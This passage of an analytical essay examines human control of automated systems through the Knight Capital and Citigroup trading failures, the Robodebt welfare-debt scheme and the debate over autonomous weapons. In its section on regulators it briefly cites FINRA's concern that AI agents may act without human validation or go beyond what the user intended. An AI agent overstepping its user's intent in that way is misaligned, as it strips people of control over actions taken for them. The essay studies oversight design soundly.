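In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code, which was to replace Power Peg, reused Power Peg's old activation flag, a setting attached to an order. Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and the router team had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups at Knight did. The people in charge could have found this weakness in advance by asking each team for its procedure. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

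At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff the error message "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them. Managers could not be expected to read such messages themselves, but they do decide which messages should interrupt somebody's work. That decision is harder than it looks in hindsight, because staff will soon ignore alerts if every error message triggers one.

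When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, 212 customer orders activated Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, they produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but the router never received that information. This was an unusually clear failure of the tracking test, because the router kept trading after the customer requests that were the reason for its trades had been met.

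Knight had limits, but none of them stopped the router. A price control did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in the first second. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down some strategies when their profit or loss exceeded set limits. The firm therefore knew how to build such a control, and its managers could have asked why the router lacked one.

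Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account as soon as the market opened, so the detection delay was very short. But they could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight passed the awareness test only in that the people responsible knew something was wrong.

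They then left it mainly to the technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because orders arriving there now activated Power Peg as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A rule on when to disconnect was the most useful one that someone in the governance layer could have written. People do not need to understand a fault before stopping a system that can stop safely. Knight would have lost some business by disconnecting the router, but its positions would have stopped growing.

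### How fast the loss grew

The unwanted positions cost Knight more than $460 million, about 7% of their combined value of $6.65 billion. These figures allow a rough estimate of what earlier action would have saved. If *r* is the rate at which positions grow, *t*₁ the detection delay and *t*₂ the time from detection to a complete stop, the position at the end is

*X* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂),

unless a hard limit *L* stops the orders first, in which case *X* = *L*. At Knight, *r* averaged about $148 million a minute. The estimates below assume that the positions grew evenly and that the loss was always 7% of them.

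| Arrangement | Time until the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| Staff disconnect the router after ten minutes | 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| An alert after five seconds, and a kill switch two minutes later | 2 minutes 5 seconds | $308 million | $21 million |
| A hard limit of $100 million on the positions (invented figure) | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |

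The estimates for early action are probably too high. The failed repair sped up the orders later on, so the positions in the first minutes were likely smaller than the average suggests, and smaller positions would also have moved prices less. A person with a kill switch and two minutes to decide could have avoided about 95% of the loss. That is better than Bainbridge's warnings about sudden takeovers might suggest, because the person only has to stop the system, not run it by hand.

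Knight's leadership had not met the rule's requirements either. In March 2012, its chief executive signed the annual certificate, supported by the signatures of eight senior employees. By mistake, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the chief executive did not notice. The SEC found that this wording did not certify what the rule requires, which was itself a violation. More seriously, the staff who carried out the reviews behind the certificate had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

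The chief executive accepted responsibility for the controls without understanding this gap, so it is difficult to trace the loss to anyone who meets both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirements. But the SEC's order faulted the firm's controls and procedures, and did not make the technician who missed the server a moral crumple zone. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) said was its first enforcement action under the rule.

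### Citigroup's basket order, 2 May 2022

A decade later, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company made a much larger mistake than Knight's, but the firm lost about a tenth as much. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,700, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

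Unlike Knight's router, this system had a person who checked the order several times before it went out. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at one that multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed had failed, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the full list. One of them came from a soft block on baskets over $100 million, but it could not show the total because of the missing data. The last confirmation box showed $196 billion, the amount left after some of the hard limits had blocked part of the order, and the trader clicked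 "OK".

The automated controls did better, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened to the order | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single orders cancelled it before it reached the trading algorithm | $248 billion | 56% |
| The algorithm's system did not accept it, because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | 2% |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion | 37% |
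| It was still open when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion | 6% |
| The algorithm sold it | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

These amounts somewhat overstate what the limits saved. The algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day, so it would have sold only a small part of the blocked shares before the trader cancelled. That slow pace was also a protection, because it gave a person time to notice. Even so, a major European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

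The staff monitoring the trading did not catch the mistake. The system produced 284 alerts within six seconds, about as quickly as the European standards require. The team that normally handled them was on leave for a bank holiday, and the colleagues covering for it passed none of them on. When prices fell, they telephoned trading desks and read newswires to find the cause. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK financial firms, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

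The trader noticed at 9:07, about ten minutes after the selling began, when a risk screen showed a large negative position and the trader expected a positive one. Cancelling took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. This fits what the laboratory experiments suggest about situation awareness, because the trader knew what the position should be and could recognise a wrong one immediately. The monitoring teams had the alerts but did not know what position to expect. The limits stopped most of the order and the trader stopped the rest, so Citigroup is not a simple example of machines rescuing a careless person.

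A limit on the whole basket would have stopped the entire trade. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank had not extended it to London. London's limit of $2 billion for each stock was too high to have much effect, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. These were all failures in the governance layer, whose members had years to correct them.

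Citigroup had also had plenty of warnings. The PRA reports that internal auditors found in 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks in the system that the trader later used. In another part of the business, traders who did not know they needed approval had made about 985 changes to a limit on order size without it, including 31 increases. In May 2021, a software bug switched off the control that detects duplicate orders, and Citigroup sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. Because that control was off, Citigroup's monitoring teams received no alert, and the exchange discovered the problem. The FCA and the PRA fined Citigroup almost £62 million between them for the weaknesses in its controls.

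### What regulators have added since

The FCA checked whether other firms had similar weaknesses in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many enforced the limits on an internal server, which stopped orders over the limit from leaving the firm. The FCA found more problems with how people oversaw the controls. Some firms had not written down who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that two firms had to give formal attestations. The review suggests that firms find it easier to install limits than to keep someone in the governance layer who understands them.

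ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it shows what European supervisors expect. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or get around it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Changing a hard limit should involve risk and compliance staff. ESMA also expects firms to catch algorithms stuck in a loop by comparing the running total of child orders with the parent order, a check that would have stopped Knight's router almost immediately.

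For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making traders take an active step, such as entering the order again, to override a warning. This would be better than a single button that dismisses hundreds of warnings, though a trader who had confused two fields could make the same mistake twice. Repeated soft warnings should also alert the monitoring staff, but at Citigroup those staff received many alerts and did not act on them.

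Regulators have also begun to consider traders' use of AI. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of an algorithm can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also explains that the rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a person approves the orders, because the algorithm has chosen their price, timing or size.

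In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, made AI agents a new focus of its annual oversight report. The law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), notes FINRA's concern that agents may act without human validation or go beyond what the user intended. FINRA describes monitoring generative AI by logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people regularly check for errors. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert writes that brokers are beginning to explore agents that devise and carry out trading strategies, and that existing rules still apply to firms that use such agents.

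Some of the older controls suit AI agents better than others. A limit on order size works the same way whether a trader, a fixed algorithm or an AI agent produced the order. Approving software changes is harder for AI agents, because the approver cannot read a new version of a language model as a programmer reads code and must rely on tests of how it behaves. A trading firm that adopts AI agents will therefore depend even more on limits outside the agent.

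### Errors that fit within the limits

The Knight and Citigroup cases support the claim that people can control automated trading without placing the orders themselves, provided that limits block bad orders before execution and someone can stop the system before losses grow large. Knight had neither protection. Citigroup had incomplete limits, but its algorithm sold slowly enough for a person to intervene. Regulators publish detailed accounts of failures, but the orders that limits reject rarely become public, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often limits work.

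Size limits also catch only large errors. If Citigroup's trader had typed one extra zero and ordered $580 million of sales, the order would have been far below the $4 billion limit the firm later introduced in London. A soft warning would have appeared, and stopping the order would again have depended on the trader reading it. Tighter limits would catch more of these mistakes but also block legitimate trades. Staff who must keep asking for exceptions will press for higher limits, as they did for good reasons in March 2020.

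Trading is also unusually easy to limit in advance, because every order has a price and a quantity and a firm can add up its exposure every second. Payments are similar, so the finance director in the earlier example could cap what her agent pays out in a day. Coding tools can check an agent's commands before running them, but no single number measures how much harm a command could do. Size limits are least useful when a system makes thousands of small decisions that each look ordinary but rest on the same mistaken rule. Stopping an algorithm can also disrupt the market, so the European standards require firms to be able to shut one down without causing disruption. Few other industries have had to plan for this in such detail.

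## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without a person checking each one

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government made hundreds of thousands of demands for money from current and former welfare recipients on the basis of one mistaken rule. The individual demands, often for a few thousand dollars, were too small for any size limit to catch. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, ran it. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy.

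The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard from 115 witnesses and collected more than 958,000 documents. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, covers the scheme from its design to its end.

### From investigations to automatic debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn in each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings themselves. Before 2015, Human Services compared the reports with the income employers had declared to the tax office and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. The department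 decided whether to claim a debt only after these checks.

Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. Human Services instead treated the employer's figure for annual earnings as correct unless the recipient disproved it online. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters. Some people had to document earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If someone did not reply, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty. The software also averaged the earnings of people who confirmed that the annual figure was right without knowing how the department would use it.

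From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients get the full amount if they earn up to A$100 a fortnight, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earn above that. These rules are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then loses her job. From January to June she truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights, a total of A$6,500.

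Her employer tells the tax office it paid her A$26,000 that year. Averaging divides the income an employer declares, *Y*, by the number of fortnights in the period, *N*, and assigns the result to every fortnight, here A$26,000/26 = A$1,000. An income of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The department adds the penalty and demands A$6,435, almost everything she received.

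| People who earned A$26,000 and claimed from January to June | Real overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Worked July to December, then truthfully reported no income | 0 | A$5,850 |
| The same, but the employer gave the exact dates of the job | 0 | 0 |
| Worked all year at A$1,000 a fortnight and reported it | 0 | 0 |
| Worked all year at A$1,000 a fortnight and reported no income | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

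The department would claim the same sum from someone who told the truth as from someone who hid half a year's wages. This fails the tracking test, because the debt did not depend on the person's income in each fortnight, which the law made decisive. The calculation worked for people with steady earnings, much as the image classifier worked when wolves appeared in snow. Exact dates of employment would have spared the woman in the example from the false debt, but employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, notes on the blog Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

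By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all. Some of them may have owed money, but averaging could not show which ones.

### What officials and ministers knew

Officials had doubts about averaging before the department raised a single Robodebt. The table follows the Royal Commission's account.

| When | What officials or ministers learned | What they did |
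|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law, and policy staff warned that it might produce wrong debts | Human Services kept averaging in its proposal |
| February 2015 | Human Services told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law | Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, told the departments to develop the plan and the legal changes |
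| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee received a proposal that omitted averaging and stated that no new law was necessary | It approved the plan |
| 2015 | In trials, only about 40% of people contacted the department | Human Services later launched the online system without properly evaluating the trials |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Journalists, welfare groups and staff reported false debts | Ministers defended the scheme in public |
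| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice was that averaging was not permissible | Officials left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised, during a court case, that averaging had no basis in statute | Human Services recalculated that person's debt as zero and sought higher advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | In November, the government stopped raising debts on that basis |

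The problem was therefore known before the harm began. The harm continued because of the delay between knowing about the problem and acting on it. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's report on officials' conduct.

In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation that could have stopped Robodebt. Social Services got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules matched the law, and ministers then cited the report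 against their critics.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) adds that Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported. The system had by then raised averaged debts against fewer than 100,000 people. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) puts the scheme's final total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Stopping was evidently possible and safe, so people in the governance layer could have intervened in time to spare most of the victims.

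### Complaints and appeals as a source of knowledge

People who no longer see individual cases can still learn from those who do. Every false debt went to someone who knew, or could find out, what they had earned, so *s* in the formula from the payments example was close to one, except for letters sent to old addresses. If only one person in a hundred had objected with good evidence, *s* × *d* would have been about 1%, and the department could have expected a valid objection after about 100 false debts. If 60% of its letters led to false debts, it sent enough letters to produce 100 of them in less than a day.

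Human Services did receive valid objections from members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could contest government decisions. They cancelled debts on the ground that averaging alone could not prove what anyone had earned. That reasoning applied to every averaged debt, so the department could have learned as much from a single ruling as from auditing thousands of files. It neither appealed the rulings nor accepted their reasoning. Instead, it corrected each debt the tribunal had ruled on and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

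Staff also warned their managers. A Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had predicted false debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's finding that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, dictated a reply within 15 minutes of hearing of it and did not address the false debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland according to The Canberra Times, believed that Kathryn Campbell, the head of her department, was being misled. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Taylor emailed Campbell in February 2017 to explain how drastically the method had changed.

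Complaints are much better at revealing a faulty rule than at measuring how many people it has harmed. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and some people paid because they could not find old payslips or could not face a dispute. A low number of appeals could mean that few debts were wrong or that few people could fight them. Complaints also reveal only mistakes that hurt someone who is likely to notice. The finance director in the payments example would hear from suppliers her agent underpaid, but not from fraudsters it paid.

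Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme are meant to get such knowledge to senior officials. The commission recommended a system for alerting them to important tribunal decisions, publication of those decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to give feedback. It also recommended that senior staff spend some time serving the public themselves, which resembles the proposal that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the underlying work.

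Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, thinks the reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways to correct an individual's debt. He finds them much weaker at ensuring that one person's successful appeal leads to a correction for everyone affected, and he warns that the workings of a future scheme could still be secret.

### Missing case officers or leaders who would not act

A common view is that Human Services should have kept a person checking every case. Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, gave the report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop" in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The old procedure supports this view, because an officer who asked the woman's employer for pay records would have seen at once that she had stopped work in December.

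But staff worked through cases by hand in the scheme's first version, in 2015, before the online system existed. They still relied on the tax office figures to raise debts against people who did not reply, because those were their instructions. Later, according to the Centrelink worker who spoke to the journalist, officers could not check the automated results against evidence that people had already provided. Before 2015, recipients were protected because an officer had to look for evidence and could act on it. Putting a person back on each case without that duty and authority would have produced the same debts more slowly.

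The table of warnings fits much better with the rival explanation, that the people governing the scheme had the information and chose not to act. The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. Lawyers, staff and tribunal members had already told senior officials most of what more reviewers would have told them.

Senior officials also had a reason to keep going, because they measured success by the number of completed reviews and the savings, and a false debt increased both. Someone who reviews only totals cannot discover a mistake that makes them look better. In the payments example, a director who judged her agent by how little it paid out would similarly be pleased when it failed to pay genuine invoices.

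People in the governance layer knew different things, however. Cabinet approved a proposal that concealed the averaging, and throughout 2016 officials sent the minister reports of success that left out the problems staff had raised. Ministers relied on officials for facts, much as officials relied on their staff. This dependence no longer excused them once the press took up the story, and the inquiry found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices.

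Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that another cause was automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. This may explain why some staff accepted the debts they saw, but not why senior officials gave the Ombudsman a false account, since people who merely trusted the software would have had nothing to hide.

Case-level review could still have done more than delay the harm. Officers with their old powers would have prevented many false debts, and at 20,000 files a year the rest would have affected far fewer people. The leaders' decisions explain why the scheme began and continued after the warnings, while the removal of investigations explains how it could reach half a million people. But case officers were not an independent safeguard, because the same leaders decided what officers could check and whether to employ them.

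### Who answered for it

Once the government conceded, it cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion and refunded the A$746 million that some 381,000 people had already paid. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, although ministers had expected large savings. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion, most of it debt that the government had no right to collect. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the new payments go to about 125,000 people. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports another dispute, over how the payments are distributed.

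Several bodies held named officials to account, with modest results. In 2024, an inquiry into breaches of the public service code of conduct found that Campbell had broken the code 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times, SBS News reported. But the inquiry also concluded that no single person was accountable for the whole scheme, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024). Some senior officials had given junior staff unmanageable amounts of work, then used this to explain why the department had overlooked the risks. Leon had left the department in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended changing the law so that former agency heads and employees could face a disciplinary declaration.

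The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, but later examined six people and in 2026 found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Morrison. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

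Robodebt does better than Knight Capital on the accountability test in one respect, because investigators could trace important decisions to people who knew about the method and were responsible for what they told others. But doing so took a royal commission, an anti-corruption inquiry and, in Withnell's case, 11 years. While the scheme was running, a recipient who wanted someone to answer for a debt could at most get their own case corrected.

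### A fixed calculation as evidence about AI

Robodebt used no AI. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023), the centre's director, Anton van den Hengel, calls it ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. The inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described business rules that could not depart from defined actions. The case is still good evidence of how leaders treat warnings when a system gives them the results they want, because that behaviour does not depend on the technology.

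Robodebt is weaker evidence about how hard an AI system's mistakes are to find. Anyone could have exposed the flaw in income averaging by checking it against one casual worker's payslips. A machine-learning model that estimated which recipients were hiding income might be accurate for most people but badly wrong about a group such as seasonal workers, and nobody could find the fault by reading a rule. Appeals would also reveal less. A tribunal that rejected averaging had identified the flaw in every averaged debt, but a ruling that a model was wrong about one fruit picker would not show whether it was wrong about others.

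AI might also have removed the department's reason for cutting investigations. An agent that could request pay records from employers and compare them with each fortnight's report could do much of an officer's work at a fraction of the cost, perhaps for all 866,857 cases. But it would still take instructions from the same leaders. If they told it to average people's income whenever an employer didn't reply, it would probably do so, as the staff did in 2015.

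The courts eventually forced the government to stop because averaging broke a specific law. Carney imagines a similar scheme that is lawful but wrong, and another that relies on a sophisticated AI model. He doubts that either would have ended under the pre-reform rules without a change of government.

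## Weapons: control over each attack or over the whole targeting process

Nobody can undo a mistaken attack in the way the Australian government could refund the money it had wrongly collected. Diplomats and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about where human control over weapons has to lie. The United Nations describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for years, mostly to defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

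### The demand for control over individual attacks

In March 2013, a British minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, explained why this promise meant little. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had considered a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor. The paper called letting the drone fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step" and said this could be legal. A minister could still say that such a drone was under human control, because someone would have chosen its mission.

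Article 36 replied that a person always sets some of a weapon's parameters, but that this alone is not enough. It wanted international law to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The operator and the people planning an attack would need to know about the target area, why each target was suggested and the weapon's likely effects there. The operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon made several attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

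This directly rejects the idea that people can keep control just by setting the rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate.

Article 36 also gives a reason for human control that would remain even if the software improved. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it does not specify how much harm a given advantage can justify. The group argues that the rule therefore depends on people who make a moral judgement and are free to break the law but choose to follow it.

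### The wider loop

Two councils that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on foreign affairs and the CAVV on international law, made the opposing case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They point out that "loop" can refer to two processes. In the narrow loop, a weapon selects and attacks a specific target. The wider loop is the whole process in which armed forces set objectives, choose targets and weapons, consider the consequences for civilians and plan the operation.

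The councils' example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches a set area for enemy radars and attacks those that match its criteria. Its operators do not know which radar it will attack and cannot stop it. They are outside the narrow loop, but people have decided what type of target it may attack, where and for how long. The councils conclude that the weapon does not really make decisions, because it follows rules that people wrote. The decision to use force now comes earlier, when a commander decides to activate the weapon.

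The AIV and CAVV add that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area "since the invention of the catapult", and that the ability to redirect or abort a shot is recent. They therefore judge control by the entire targeting process, whereas Article 36 judges it by each attack.

Following the think tank CNAS (2015), the councils count an order to activate a weapon as control only if the decision is informed and conscious, there is enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon has been tested and is in the hands of trained people. The commander has to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether civilians are in the area. The councils expect people to have more control when a weapon has a narrow task, works briefly, cannot move far and operates in simple surroundings. People lose control if nobody can predict what the weapon will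 do, as might happen if it changed its own rules after learning from experience. The councils see no gap in accountability, because a commander who accepts a substantial risk of malfunction may be reckless under criminal law.

In 2015 AIV and CAVV also saw no need for new law on human control, but their 2021 update, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was subtitled "The importance of regulation and investment". According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch green party GroenLinks objected to the approach and said the government should demand at least control "on the loop". The government replied that it rejected fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant those outside human control altogether.

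Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who had observed the Dutch committee's meetings, added evidence about how armed forces work. Her *Autonomous weapons* (2018) appeared on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, though she wrote it in her own name. It describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to within range and presses a switch when the computer suggests it. They probably never see the compound, and they do not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

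If control means an informed judgement by the person who releases the weapon, then much ordinary bombing by human pilots lacks it. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control at different stages, and that the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. She developed the argument further in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The Modern War Institute at West Point reaches a similar view using the example of an imagined autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. It considers asking only about the operator a mistake, because the designers and the planner who brought the weapon into the area also made decisions.

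Ekelhof's example sets a realistic baseline, but it supports the Dutch position less than it seems to. The planners in her example studied one particular compound and approved an attack on it, whereas a commander who activates a Harpy approves a category of target. Both decisions belong to the wider loop, but only the planners' decision includes the judgement about the particular attack that Article 36 wants. One can accept everything Ekelhof reports about the pilot and still insist that somebody must examine each target.

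### Why critics want a judgement about the particular attack

The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid causing excessive civilian harm, and take precautions to reduce that harm. In its objection, the ICRC (2026) argues that these duties depend on human judgement in a specific context, which people cannot delegate to a machine. Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. To comply with the law, the commander therefore has to assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

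This is a legal version of the tracking condition, because it concerns what the weapon would do in circumstances that may never arise. A commander can perhaps meet it for a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship in an empty sea. But suppose a commander sends a weapon to search an uninhabited valley for six hours, and in the third hour refugees stop beside one of its targets. The commander decided before they arrived, so nobody weighed their lives against the value of that target, and better planning cannot fully solve this problem.

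The military blog article *Operationalising human control* concludes that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that armed forces may have to design autonomous systems to work at human speed. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch approach too permissive. They also criticise overly restrictive proposals, because they think no single formula can suit every weapon and every use.

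The ethical objection would remain even if a weapon never broke the law. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC links human control to human agency, dignity and moral responsibility, and finds these concerns most acute when a weapon targets people directly. A supporter of control over the whole targeting process can reply that a commander who authorises an attack on a category of people has still intended their deaths and can be held responsible for them. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle the moral disagreement over whether such an attack respects the dignity of a person whom nobody individually chose to kill.

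In practice, the two sides recommend many of the same limits. The ICRC's proposed rules in *Autonomous weapons* would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and would require supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off. The Dutch councils also see limiting a mission's area and duration as a way to keep control. The two sides disagree about weapons like the Harpy, which operate within such limits but nobody can stop when circumstances change, and about weapons aimed at people, which the ICRC would ban.

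### The American standard and the UN talks

At a 2015 meeting recorded by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States called meaningful human control "too narrow" and practically a ban on autonomous weapons. Its own standard, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), is that autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

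The directive does not say what level is appropriate. American diplomats explained in a 2018 working paper that it could vary with the weapon and its use, and that judgement need not mean manual control. This flexibility fits the wider loop, because a commander can exercise judgement over the use of force without examining each attack. Most of the safeguards also belong to the governance layer. The directive calls for realistic testing and training, and for senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review. The directive also calls for weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or request further input.

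The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC appealed for a binding agreement and warned that humanity was close to crossing "a moral red line". By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

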